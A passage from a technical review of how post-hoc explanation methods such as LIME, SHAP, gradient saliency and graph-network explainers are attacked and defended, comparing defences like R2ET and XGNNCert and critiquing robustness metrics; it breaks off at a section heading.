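The defence worked very well on COMPAS, even against the stronger attacker. On German Credit, it lost more than half its benefit once the attacker had the generator. On Communities and Crime, the filtered version usually ranked race among the top 10 of 100 columns. A random ranking would place it there 10% of the time, and ordinary LIME under attack did so about as often. But even the filtered version almost never ranked race first, so an auditor who looks only at the top few columns would still miss the bias.

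None of these defences changes the model's predictions, so clean accuracy stays the same. Saito and colleagues checked the quality of the explanations by measuring precision. They took other rows that match the explained row on the columns named as important, and calculated the share that receive the same prediction. Precision rose by 1.8 points on COMPAS and 3.3 on German Credit, and fell by 2.2 on Communities and Crime. The paper gives no figures for the generator's training time.

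Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tested a similar idea, focused sampling, on the same three datasets. They tried three generators with LIME, SHAP and IME. IME is a slower method that estimates Shapley values by swapping in values from the data and averaging the changes in output. The biased models were again simple rules, and the attackers could use the same generators as the auditor.

The best generator, based on a random forest, made LIME considerably more robust on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime. A generator based on a neural network made LIME less robust, probably because of poorly chosen settings. SHAP improved less than LIME, and IME was already quite robust. The main results are in a colour-coded chart with broad bands, so they don't allow a precise comparison with CTGAN.

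Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suggest that Communities and Crime is difficult because many of its columns are shares of the same population and have to add up to 1. A generator is unlikely to reproduce these relationships exactly, and a detector can learn to spot the violations. The defence in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022), a nearest-neighbour method for detecting and countering the attack, also had trouble with this dataset. In one test, it raised the sensitive column to second place in LIME's ranking but not to first.

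Focused sampling changed LIME's explanations considerably, even when the model wasn't designed to deceive the explainer, but it hardly changed those of SHAP and IME. In preliminary tests, IME needed 30–50% fewer samples to reach a stable result with the forest-based generator. The generator was slow, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja wanted to rewrite it in a more efficient programming language. They also argue that the law should give inspectors access to the training data, because inspectors can't build a realistic generator without it.

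### Knockoffs

An ideal version of SHAP would fill in the missing columns with values that fit the columns it keeps. This requires a separate distribution for every possible subset of columns, and a table with 20 columns has more than a million subsets. Knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the columns, avoid this problem because the auditor can generate them once and use them for every subset. They are made so that swapping any set of columns for their copies leaves the overall distribution of the table unchanged.

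A replication of the German Credit attack compared ordinary SHAP with SHAP using knockoffs on 99 applicants, with a random forest as the detector and ten knockoffs per applicant. Ordinary SHAP again pointed to the loan rate, while SHAP with knockoffs showed that gender mattered for most applicants. The detector recognised every real row, so the biased model still made all the real decisions.

The guarantee holds only if the knockoffs are valid. According to *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, in most realistic cases they don't follow the same distribution as the original columns. Knockoffs also carry information from the columns that SHAP is supposed to hide, which narrows the range of values SHAP fills in and tends to shrink the scores.

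### Realistic rows can blame the wrong column

Realistic sampling can also make explanations less faithful. Suppose two columns always have the same value, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs the value of the first. For a row with the value 1 in both, ordinary SHAP gives the first column a score of 0.5 and the second a score of 0. If SHAP fills in only realistic values, knowing either column reveals the other, so each gets 0.25, even though the model never uses the second.

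Unrealistic rows can be useful when the model wasn't built to deceive the explainer. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* proves that a low average SHAP score justifies removing a column if the average covers artificial combinations of values as well as real ones. A developer deciding which columns to drop may therefore be better off including artificial rows, although an auditor who suspects deception needs realistic ones.

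### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, tried to defend LIME and SHAP by multiplying each column's LIME score by its SHAP score, hoping to combine LIME's resistance to weak detectors with SHAP's more gradual decline against strong ones. They tested this only on COMPAS, where the explanation's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75 and then fell gradually.

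The attacks in this test targeted LIME or SHAP, but not the two combined. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents a fair comparison and leave an attack on the combined method to future work. They also leave open how well the combined method explains honest models.

Multiplying the scores is risky because a zero from either method makes the product zero, whatever the other method's score. In an example from Slack and colleagues, the attack changed LIME's score for race from −0.42 to 0, so the product would be 0 even if SHAP still ranked race first. An average would have kept some of SHAP's evidence, although Chauhan and colleagues rejected a weighted average because it loses information when the methods disagree.

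### Attacking the inputs of tree ensembles

LIME and SHAP both choose their artificial rows at random, so running either one twice on the same row can produce different top features, as *Provably Stable Rankings with SHAP and LIME* (2024) points out. A robustness test that changes the input but not the model has to separate this variation from the effect of the changed input. For tree ensembles, TreeSHAP avoids the problem by calculating Shapley values exactly from the structure of the trees.

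Attacking a tree ensemble is harder than attacking a neural network. Each tree compares features with fixed thresholds, and its output is constant between them, so a tiny change to the input usually has no effect and the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (July 2026) studied this problem in classifiers that detect phishing links and network intrusions. Their study covers random forests and XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

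The attacks were designed to change the prediction, not the attribution. They could move each column by up to 0.3 standard deviations. ZOO estimates the gradient by moving one column at a time and measuring the change in the loss. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. The robustness index is the model's average accuracy over limits on how far each column can move, from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations.

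| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Robustness index, ZOO | Robustness index, Square Attack | Explanation stability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 97.7% | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.287 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 98.1% | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.111 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 96.4% | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.142 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 97.4% | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.068 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 99.8% | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.214 |
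| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 99.8% | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.159 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 99.8% | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.140 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 99.9% | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.056 |

On the phishing data, XGBoost scored 0.98 against ZOO and 0.36 against Square Attack. The ZOO score was high because the attack was weak. Its small test movements rarely crossed a threshold, so it had almost no gradient to follow. Increasing its search from 20 steps to 200 made no difference on this dataset. A researcher who used only ZOO would have concluded that XGBoost was more robust than the random forest, but Square Attack showed the opposite.

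### The explanation stability index

The last column of the table measures how TreeSHAP scores change under ZOO. If D(ε) is the average absolute change in the scores at budget ε, the index is:

ESI = 1 − average over ε of D(ε)/D(0.3)

Rajhans and Khawarey conclude from the low XGBoost values that an attack too weak to change a prediction can still disturb its explanation. Security analysts who use SHAP to investigate alerts could then look in the wrong place.

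The index divides every change by the change at the largest budget, so it doesn't measure the size of the disturbance. However large the final change is, the index is 0.5 if the scores drift steadily as the budget grows, and close to 0 if they jump to their final level at the smallest budget. With the ten budgets in this study, such a jump gives about 0.056 by the usual method of approximating the average, which matches XGBoost's value on HIKARI-2021. This suggests that almost all the change came at the smallest budget, though the change itself may have been small.

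Rajhans and Khawarey say that the index works better for following one model across budgets than for comparing models. In their results for Square Attack on HIKARI-2021, for example, XGBoost had a better index than the random forest (0.176 compared with 0.093), although its SHAP scores changed about ten times as much. That factor of ten is also hard to interpret, because TreeSHAP expresses XGBoost's scores in log-odds and the random forest's in probabilities.

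The random forest's advantage under ZOO also varied between runs. It had the higher index in all five runs on UNSW-NB15, in four of five each on the phishing data and HIKARI-2021, and in three of five on NF-ToN-IoT. The index also doesn't require the predicted class to stay the same, so some of the change in explanations under a successful attack may be what a faithful explanation should show.

As a defence, the researchers retrained the models with extra rows altered by Square Attack, equal to 25% of the original training set. On the phishing data, XGBoost's robustness index rose from 0.37 to 0.76, and its clean accuracy fell by 0.1 points. The random forest's index fell from 0.77 to 0.72. These indices measure the robustness of predictions, and the paper reports no stability index for the retrained models, so it doesn't show whether the defence made their explanations more robust.

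The altered rows may also be impossible in practice, because the attacks change each column separately, even though the number of bytes in a network connection depends on the number of packets. Some test rows are therefore unrealistic for the same reason as the rows LIME generates.

### Neural networks for tables

*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) used more realistic changes to test explanations of neural networks on eight tabular datasets. The researchers left out LIME and SHAP, which are known to be unstable, and combined Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network by fixed rules. The networks were undefended, unlike those in the R2ET experiments on tables.

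The robustness test made 100 copies of each row by moving its values slightly towards those of a nearby real row, and discarded any copy that changed the predicted class. The row's robustness score is the average Spearman correlation between its explanation and those of the remaining copies. The test classified a row as robust if its own score and the score predicted from similar rows were both at least 0.80, and as uncertain if only its own score was.

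They also compared two ways of combining the three explanations. One averages the features' ranks, with extra weight for low scores and a penalty for features whose sign differs between methods. The other is a simple average of the scores.

| Dataset | Robust rows, combined ranks | Robust rows, average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Beans | 74.6% | 93.0% |
| Cancer | 62.0% | 100.0% |
| Mushroom | 0.0% | 0.0% |
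| White wine | 7.5% | 56.5% |
| Adult | 63.4% | 72.6% |
| Bank | 65.2% | 44.6% |
| HELOC | 62.8% | 60.6% |
| Ocean | 79.1% | 53.5% |

The method of combination made a large difference, and neither method was more robust on every dataset. The networks for the mushroom data classified every row correctly, but no explanation counted as robust. Every column in that dataset is categorical, so the smallest possible change replaces one category with another, much as an attack on text has to replace a whole word. Vascotto and colleagues attribute the result to using the same threshold for every dataset.

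To check whether low scores predicted disagreement between networks, they trained two more networks of different sizes on each dataset. On HELOC, the three networks disagreed about the predicted class for 43.6% of the rows with scores below 0.80 and 17.8% of the other rows. On the beans data, the figures were 4.4% and 4.7%, so low scores did not predict disagreement there.

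## What happens when one defence is tested on tables, images and graphs?

Most of the experiments so far tested a defence on a single type of data. In 2024, Chen, Guo and colleagues tested R2ET, the defence that widens the gaps between feature scores and lowers input curvature, on three tables, three image collections and two collections of graphs. They attacked the explanations in the same way each time.

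### The eight datasets

| Dataset | Input | Network | Features scored | k | Undefended AUC | Lowest AUC accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Table | Two-layer | 28 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Bank | Table | Two-layer | 18 | 8 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| COMPAS | Table | Two-layer | 16 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| MNIST | Pairs of images | Siamese, convolutional | 784 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images | ResNet-18 | 1,024 | 50 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
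| ROCT | Medical scans | ResNet | 512 | 50 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| ADHD | Pairs of brain graphs | Siamese, graph | 6,555 | 50 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| BP | Pairs of brain graphs | Siamese, graph | 3,240 | 50 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. These figures can't be compared with the percentage-point losses in the earlier experiments, which measured accuracy. Chen, Guo and colleagues say they reported only defended models that reached the AUC in the last column.

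A Siamese network runs two inputs through the same layers and predicts whether they belong to the same class. The MNIST pairs were images of the digits 3 and 8. For the brain data, the network compared a new person's graph with one from the training set. On ROCT, the explanation scored 512 neurons near the end of the network instead of pixels, so that result concerns which internal units respond most to a scan.

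The attack tries to close the gaps in importance between the top k features and all the others, taking up to 1,000 small steps on the tables and up to 100 on the images and graphs. The explanation it targets is the plain gradient, which is multiplied by the input for the graphs.

The experiments compared R2ET with weight decay, Softplus, a Hessian penalty estimated by finite differences and a fast form of adversarial training. On the tables, they also included an exact Hessian penalty and SSR, which needed too much computation for larger inputs. The adversarial training took about as long as R2ET. It searched for inputs that disrupted the feature ranking and trained the network to label them correctly, so it differs from the multi-step method in the image experiments. The comparison did not include IG-SUM-NORM or ART.

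### Top-k overlap under attack

R2ET's four variants use either all pairs of top and lower features or only the closest pairs, with or without the Hessian term. The table gives top-k overlap as a percentage.

| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ROCT | ADHD | BP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 87.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 71.9 | 45.5 | 69.4 |
| Weight decay | 91.7 | 82.4 | 87.7 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 77.2 | 47.6 | 69.4 |
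| Softplus | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 73.9 | 42.5 | 68.7 |
| Hessian penalty, estimated | 87.1 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 78.9 | 58.2 | 75.0 |
| Hessian penalty, exact | 89.6 | 81.9 | 77.2 | – | – | – | – | – |
| SSR | 91.2 | 76.3 | 82.1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Fast adversarial training | 68.4 | 80.0 | 84.2 | 56.0 | 61.6 | 78.0 | 59.4 | 72.0 |
| R2ET, all pairs | 92.1 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 79.3 | 71.6 | 71.5 |
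| R2ET, closest pairs | 87.8 | 75.1 | 82.1 | 85.3 | 78.0 | 79.1 | 58.8 | 73.8 |
| R2ET, all pairs, no Hessian | 97.5 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 82.8 | 67.3 | 79.4 | 60.7 | 70.9 |
| R2ET, closest pairs, no Hessian | 93.5 | 95.8 | 95.3 | 81.6 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 64.2 | 72.4 |

On every dataset, at least one R2ET variant did better than the undefended model. The best variant raised the overlap from 83.0% to 100.0% on Bank, from 59.0% to 85.7% on MNIST, from 66.5% to 78.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 45.5% to 71.6% on ADHD.

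No single variant of R2ET was best on every dataset, so each dataset's best score is the highest of four. The full version, with all pairs and the Hessian term, did worse than no defence on Bank (80.4% against 83.0%). R2ET's best variant beat the best competing defence by only 0.1 points on Adult, 0.5 on MNIST and ROCT, and 0.9 on CIFAR-10, and only the CIFAR-10 lead was statistically significant. R2ET won clearly on Bank and ADHD but lost clearly on COMPAS, where Softplus alone reached 99.5%.

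Softplus did very well on all three tables and adds no training passes, so it is the obvious defence to try first on a small network for tabular data. On the images and graphs it gained at most 3.9 points, and it lost points on ADHD and BP.

Fast adversarial training was the least reliable defence. Compared with the undefended model, it lowered the overlap by 19.2 points on Adult and also lowered it on Bank, MNIST and CIFAR-10, but raised it by 13.9 points on ADHD. Adversarial training with longer searches had produced large gains on small images in 2019 and 2020, so these results are stronger evidence against the fast version than against adversarial training in general.

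### The graph results and their AUCs

The ADHD result is less impressive when prediction quality is taken into account. Chen, Guo and colleagues state that every ADHD model had an AUC of at least 0.74, but their appendix gives 0.717 for the R2ET variant that reached 71.6% overlap, compared with 0.766 for the undefended network. The only R2ET variant with an AUC above 0.74 used the closest pairs and the Hessian term. Its AUC was 0.759 and its overlap was 58.8%, which reduces the gain from 26.1 points to 13.3. The plain Hessian penalty performed almost the same, with an AUC of 0.762 and an overlap of 58.2%.

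On BP, the ranking also depends on which models are included. The Hessian penalty had the highest overlap, 75.0%, but the researchers put the result in brackets because its AUC was 0.658, below the 0.67 they required. Fast adversarial training had an even lower AUC, 0.641, but its overlap appears without brackets. An earlier version of the paper, *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), listed BP among the datasets on which R2ET didn't rank first. R2ET with the closest pairs raised overlap by only 4.4 points over the undefended network, but its AUC was also slightly higher (0.689 against 0.681).

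### When does lowering curvature help?

The estimated Hessian penalty gained between 5.6 and 26.2 points on the five image and graph datasets and lost between 0.5 and 4.6 on the three tables. Poor estimates of the Hessian don't fully explain the losses, because the exact penalty also lost points on Bank and COMPAS. Chen, Guo and colleagues therefore recommend dropping the Hessian term from R2ET when inputs have few features and keeping it when they have many. They reason that a network can easily keep the scores of a few features apart, but with thousands of features it helps more to make all the scores harder to change.

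Their other experiments weaken this rule. The figures below are the percentage-point gains in top-k overlap from the estimated Hessian penalty. For the last column, the researchers retrained the finished undefended model for at most ten passes through the data.

| Dataset | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 8 | k = 8, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | +20.7 | +11.0 | −0.5 | +4.5 |
| Bank | −11.0 | +2.5 | −4.6 | +2.2 |
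| COMPAS | +33.8 | +5.8 | −1.6 | +0.9 |

The penalty helped on every table with k = 5, and it almost completely protected the top features on Adult and COMPAS with k = 2. It therefore did poorly in the main results partly because those tests used the top eight features out of 16 to 28. The penalty would be worth testing for a lender that has to report two or three reasons for a refusal.

Both the number of features and the network architecture differed between the datasets. The tests used two-layer networks with 32 hidden units for the tables, convolutional networks for the images and Siamese graph networks for the graphs. The architecture could explain some of the pattern, and separating its effect from that of the number of features would require training several architectures on the same data.

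The retraining results suggest that the owner of an existing model may not have to train a new one from scratch. Across the four R2ET variants and three tables, retraining gave a higher overlap than training from scratch in ten of the 12 cases. The overlap was the same in one case and lower in the other, the full version on COMPAS (85.1% against 92.0%).

### Thickness as an explanation

Chen, Guo and colleagues use thickness, the average score gap along the paths from an input to its altered copies, to explain why the best method varies between datasets. R2ET trains only on a lower bound of thickness, so it can improve the bound and still produce a model with lower thickness than a rival method does. On COMPAS, for example, Softplus had a thickness of 0.9999 and an overlap of 99.5%, while the full R2ET had a thickness of 0.9865 and an overlap of 92.0%. In all six datasets for which they give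 figures, the model with the highest overlap also had the highest thickness or tied for it.

Thickness also predicted which individual inputs would take the most steps to attack. For R2ET on COMPAS, thickness had a correlation of 0.89 with the number of steps the attack needed to swap the first pair of features, while the size of the Hessian had a correlation of only 0.06.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers measured thickness along the path to inputs that the attack had found, so the measurement already contains much of the outcome it is supposed to predict. When they used random noise instead, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.31 on COMPAS and from 0.50 to 0.11 on BP.

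The reported values also can't be average gaps, because the undefended Adult model has a thickness of 0.99 while its largest scores are only about 0.14. The values fit a variant that the paper also describes, the share of the path on which a pair keeps its original order. This variant is closely related to top-k overlap, which is based on the order at the end of the path.

Below first place, thickness and overlap often rank the models differently. On COMPAS, fast adversarial training had the lowest thickness of any model (0.917, compared with 0.953 for the undefended model), but both models had an overlap of 84.2%. Thickness describes what a robust ranking looks like, but someone who has already run an attack to measure it could compare the overlaps instead.

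### Correcting for chance

The undefended model kept 84.2% of its top features on COMPAS and 69.4% on BP, but that doesn't mean the COMPAS explanations are more robust. If an attack replaced the ranking with a random one, each of the original top k of n features would still have a k/n chance of landing in the new top k. That chance is 50% on COMPAS (8 of 16 features) and about 6% on MNIST (50 of 784).

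A simple correction puts a random ranking at 0 and a perfectly preserved one at 100%. With P for the measured overlap:

corrected overlap = (P − k/n) / (1 − k/n)

For the undefended COMPAS model, this gives (0.842 − 0.5)/0.5, or 68.4%. Applied to the undefended model and the best R2ET variant on each dataset, it gives the following figures, all in per cent or percentage points:

| Dataset | Chance overlap | Undefended, corrected | Best R2ET, corrected | Gain before correction | Gain after correction |
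|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 28.6 | 82.6 | 96.5 | 9.9 | 13.9 |
| Bank | 44.4 | 69.4 | 100.0 | 17.0 | 30.6 |
| COMPAS | 50.0 | 68.4 | 90.6 | 11.1 | 22.2 |
| MNIST | 6.4 | 56.2 | 84.7 | 26.7 | 28.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 64.8 | 76.9 | 11.5 | 12.1 |
| ROCT | 9.8 | 68.9 | 77.2 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| ADHD | 0.8 | 45.1 | 71.4 | 26.1 | 26.3 |
| BP | 1.5 | 68.9 | 73.4 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

The undefended COMPAS and BP models are almost equally robust, at 68.4% and 68.9%. Bank replaces MNIST as the dataset with the largest gain, and the gain on COMPAS goes from slightly smaller than the gain on CIFAR-10 to nearly twice its size.

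Correcting for chance overlap doesn't change the order of defences on the same dataset with the same k, because it rescales all their scores in the same way. It removes one obstacle to comparing datasets, but it can't adjust for the fact that a step of a given size means something different for a column of a table, a pixel and a connection in the brain.

### Does the gain transfer to other explanation methods?

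R2ET trains on the plain gradient, but a user may prefer SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. Chen, Guo and colleagues tested both on six of the datasets without retraining the networks. The ranges cover the four R2ET variants.

| Dataset | SmoothGrad, undefended | SmoothGrad, R2ET | Integrated Gradients, undefended | Integrated Gradients, R2ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 94.0 | 97.4–99.3 | 71.8 | 54.0–57.3 |
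| Bank | 90.0 | 85.1–100.0 | 88.1 | 80.3–100.0 |
| COMPAS | 92.9 | 93.5–99.7 | 94.7 | 93.6–100.0 |
| MNIST | 67.9 | 86.8–88.5 | 82.8 | 88.7–90.4 |
| ADHD | 39.0 | 50.1–67.2 | 56.9 | 51.4–65.8 |
| BP | 59.6 | 64.0–65.6 | 60.8 | 63.9–66.0 |

R2ET's gain over the undefended model mostly holds with other explanation methods. With SmoothGrad, R2ET beat the undefended model in 22 of the 24 combinations of variant and dataset. The two exceptions were on Bank, where the same variants had also failed to beat it with the plain gradient. With Integrated Gradients, R2ET beat the undefended model in 16 of 24.

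Adult is the clear exception. All four variants made Integrated Gradients much less robust on it, reducing the chance-corrected overlap from 60.5% to between 35.6% and 40.2%. R2ET and its variants don't have the highest overlap for Adult with Integrated Gradients, or for COMPAS with either the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, although the paper says they do with every explanation method. Every other defence tested on Adult with Integrated Gradients also did worse than no defence, so the problem isn't specific to R2ET.

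R2ET steadies the gradient near real inputs, but Integrated Gradients also depends on gradients all the way back to the baseline, where the training has no direct effect. This could be a reason, but the same is true of the other five datasets, so it doesn't explain why Adult went wrong.

Sometimes changing the explanation method achieves most of what the defence does. On MNIST, switching from the plain gradient to Integrated Gradients raised the undefended model's overlap from 59.0% to 82.8% without retraining, and R2ET then added at most 7.6 points. On BP, the same switch lowered the overlap from 69.4% to 60.8%.

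### Are the defended explanations still faithful?

Chen, Guo and colleagues checked faithfulness by removing the top features, keeping only the top features, and counting how many had to be removed before the prediction flipped. For the variant with the highest overlap, all three measures improved on Adult and ADHD. On MNIST, two improved and the third stayed the same. On Bank, removing the top features changed the prediction more than before (0.32 against 0.14), which is an improvement, but the other two measures got worse. On BP, two measures got slightly worse.

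The results don't suggest that R2ET generally makes explanations stable by making them uninformative. But each model is scored on how its own output changes when features are removed, so a difference in scores between two models can come from the networks or from the explanations.

### A certified defence for graph explanations

R2ET's tests on two graph datasets cover only one kind of attack, small changes to the numbers in a brain graph. In a molecule or a social network, an attacker is more likely to add or delete edges. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that changing a few edges can drastically alter the explanation while leaving the prediction correct, even if the attacker knows little about the explanation method. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with GXAttack, a search that uses full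 access to the network.

The same team then developed a defence with a proof. XGNNCert, from Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, limits how far any change to a given number of edges can move the explanation, here the k most important edges. It works by voting:

1. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns the two node numbers into an arbitrary-looking integer, assigns every possible edge to one of T groups (70 by default).
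2. The algorithm builds T smaller graphs. Each contains the real edges of one group plus every possible edge, real or not, from about 30% of the other groups.
3. The network labels each small graph, and the most common label wins.
4. An ordinary explanation method scores the edges in each small graph that received the winning label. An edge gets a vote whenever it is among the top 30%, and the k real edges with the most votes form the explanation.

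The edges added in step 2 don't depend on the input, so an attacker can't influence them. Adding or deleting one edge therefore changes only one small graph, and changing M edges changes at most M small graphs. No vote count can rise or fall by more than M. If an edge in the explanation has 40 votes and the edge with the most votes outside it has 30, their order can't change with up to four changed edges, because the gap shrinks by at most eight. The predicted label is protected for the same reason.

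The experiments used three sets of artificial graphs, in which a planted shape is the correct explanation, and two sets of molecules. In the table, explanation accuracy is the share of reported edges that belong to the correct explanation. The last two columns show top-k overlap after the 2024 attack changed two edges outside the explanation. V-InfoR is an earlier defence from 2023 that has no guarantee.

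| Dataset | Clean accuracy: ordinary | Clean accuracy: XGNNCert | Explanation accuracy: ordinary | Explanation accuracy: XGNNCert | Overlap: V-InfoR | Overlap: XGNNCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House shapes | 92.0% | 90.5% | 74.0% | 72.5% | 51.6% | 92.6% |
| Diamond shapes | 96.5% | 93.5% | 74.5% | 72.9% | 26.9% | 100.0% |
| Wheel shapes | 91.5% | 90.0% | 62.9% | 57.1% | 34.7% | 95.8% |
| Benzene | 75.8% | 72.3% | 55.2% | 46.8% | 16.2% | 98.6% |
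| Fluoride-carbonyl | 71.1% | 69.2% | 53.1% | 37.3% | 36.8% | 98.6% |

XGNNCert kept almost all of the explanation on every dataset. But the attack results include no undefended explainer, so they show an advantage over V-InfoR, not a robustness gain as defined for the other defences. The overlap also needs correcting for chance, because a wheel has eight edges and the graphs average about 14, so two unrelated explanations would share about 57% of their edges. V-InfoR kept only 35%, so a directed attack can push the overlap well below chance.

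XGNNCert lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 to 3.5 points on these five datasets, although *ATEX-CF* (2026), a paper on another kind of graph explanation, credits it with stable explanations "without sacrificing predictive performance". With a different graph network, clean accuracy fell by 8.6 points on the fluoride-carbonyl molecules. Explanation accuracy on the same molecules fell from 53.1% to 37.3%, so XGNNCert's explanations hardly changed under attack but were mostly wrong. With 50 groups instead of 70, explanation accuracy would have fallen by only 7.9 points, although more groups generally allow a stronger guarantee.

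The proven guarantee is also much weaker than the measured results. For house shapes, it covers an average of 6.2 changed edges, a large share of the roughly 16 in the graph, but ensures only that two edges of the house survive. A house has six edges according to the dataset description (the text gives five), and two random choices of six edges would share 2.3 on average. Unlike that average, the guarantee holds even against the worst possible attack.

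Each explanation requires running the underlying explainer T times, although the runs can be done in parallel. The tests also left out GNNExplainer, one of the best-known methods, because it gives significantly different explanations when run twice on the same graph.

### Explanations that survive edge changes

An explanation can also be called robust if it stays valid when the rest of the graph changes. *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) looks for a part of the graph that produces the predicted label on its own and whose removal changes the label. Both properties must still hold after any change to up to k pairs of nodes outside that part.

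The algorithm, RoboGExp, starts with a small explanation and repeatedly finds the connections outside it that could do most to change the label. It adds them to the explanation, where the attacker can't alter them, and checks the result. If it finds no suitable part of the graph, it returns the whole graph, which is perfectly robust but explains nothing. Checking an explanation is computationally intractable in general, but the paper gives an efficient method for one family of graph networks if the number of changes at each node is also limited.

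RoboGExp suits a chemist who wants to know whether an explanation of a molecule's toxicity would still hold for slightly different molecules. It doesn't guarantee that an explainer would pick the same atoms for those molecules, which is what top-k overlap measures.

### Stability without an attacker

Explanations of graph networks can also be unstable without an attacker. Some graph networks select important edges and base their prediction on that selection. If such a network receives its own selection as input, it may select different edges. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the messages that nodes receive from their neighbours, which change when the other edges are weakened. On artificial graphs with a known correct explanation, the scores that changed were mainly those of unimportant edges.

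Their remedy, Self-Denoising, explains the graph twice and lowers the score of every edge that moved:

new score = first score × (1 − η × change between the two scores)

where η sets the strength and negative results become zero. Suppose an unimportant edge scores 0.80 and then 0.50, and an important one scores 0.70 and then 0.68. With η = 1, the new scores are 0.56 and 0.69, which puts the important edge on top. The method needs no retraining and adds about 4–6% to the computation. An attacker who adds edges also changes the messages between nodes, so Self-Denoising might help against attribution attacks as well, but Tai and colleagues designed it for re-explanation and that use remains untested.

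Other tests add random noise. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) found that the explanations from its own method, RCExplainer, changed least when the input graph became noisy, and that GNNExplainer did worst on most datasets. *HiSE* (2026), which concerns graphs with several types of nodes, added meaningless features to the data and counted how many each explanation method placed among its top 10 or 20. HiSE's own explainer picked the fewest in most settings, while GNNExplainer and two methods designed for such graphs often picked more than a random choice would have. An explainer can pass this test and still be easy to attack, because the test measures which features an explanation contains, not how much the explanation changes.

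## How can a reported gain mislead?

A robustness gain is the difference between two scores, and both depend on the attack and on which models the researchers chose to report. An error in either score can create a false gain, hide a real one or reverse its sign. Changing the metric can have the same effects.

### Weak attacks

In the R2ET experiments, Chen, Guo and colleagues attacked every model with both the ranking attack described earlier and a distance attack, which is designed to maximize the Euclidean distance between the original and altered explanations. The table shows the undefended model's top-k overlap under each attack and the gain in points from the full version of R2ET.

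| Dataset | Undefended, ranking attack | Undefended, distance attack | R2ET's gain, ranking attack | R2ET's gain, distance attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.6% | 87.7% | +4.5 | +5.0 |
| Bank | 83.0% | 94.0% | −2.6 | −3.5 |
| COMPAS | 84.2% | 99.7% | +7.8 | +0.2 |
| MNIST | 59.0% | 64.0% | +26.7 | +26.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5% | 68.3% | +8.5 | +9.1 |
| ROCT | 71.9% | 77.7% | +7.4 | −6.8 |
| ADHD | 45.5% | 81.1% | +26.1 | +10.2 |
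| BP | 69.4% | 88.9% | +2.1 | +1.0 |

On ADHD, the undefended model kept 81.1% of its top features under the distance attack but only 45.5% under the ranking attack. The distance attack can increase the distance by raising scores that are already high, which leaves the ranking unchanged. A researcher who ran only the distance attack would have thought the undefended explanations fairly robust and missed more than half of R2ET's gain.

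On ROCT, a dataset of medical scans, the distance attack did more damage than the ranking attack to all eight defended models, although Chen, Guo and colleagues conclude that it can't effectively alter the top features. If each model gets the lower of its two scores, R2ET's apparent gain on that dataset becomes a loss, because its four variants score between 60.2% and 70.9% while the undefended model scores 71.9%. The plain Hessian penalty scores 78.0%. Researchers can check for this problem by running several attacks on every model and keeping the most damaging result for each input.

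An attack can also be weak because it stops too soon. Mehrpanah and colleagues allowed changes with a Euclidean length of up to 1, but their attack on gradient explanations took only 10 steps of size 0.01. If 0.01 is the length of each step, the attack could cover only a tenth of the permitted distance. They used 50 steps of size 0.05 for attention maps, so the two sets of sensitivity scores don't come from equally strong attacks. Repeating the test with more steps and larger budgets would show whether the search had stopped too soon. Running a second kind of search also helps, as XGBoost's results under ZOO and Square Attack showed.

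The attacker also needs to know about the defence. Baniecki and Biecek give an example where an average of three explanation methods stayed more stable than Guided Backpropagation, the only method the attack targeted. An attacker who knew about the averaging could target the average instead. For the brain graphs, Chen, Guo and colleagues compared several ways of keeping the prediction constant during the attack, chose the one most damaging to the undefended model, and used it on the defended models too. The options differed by only a few points, but choosing separately for each model would have been fairer.

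### How ReLU can stall an attack

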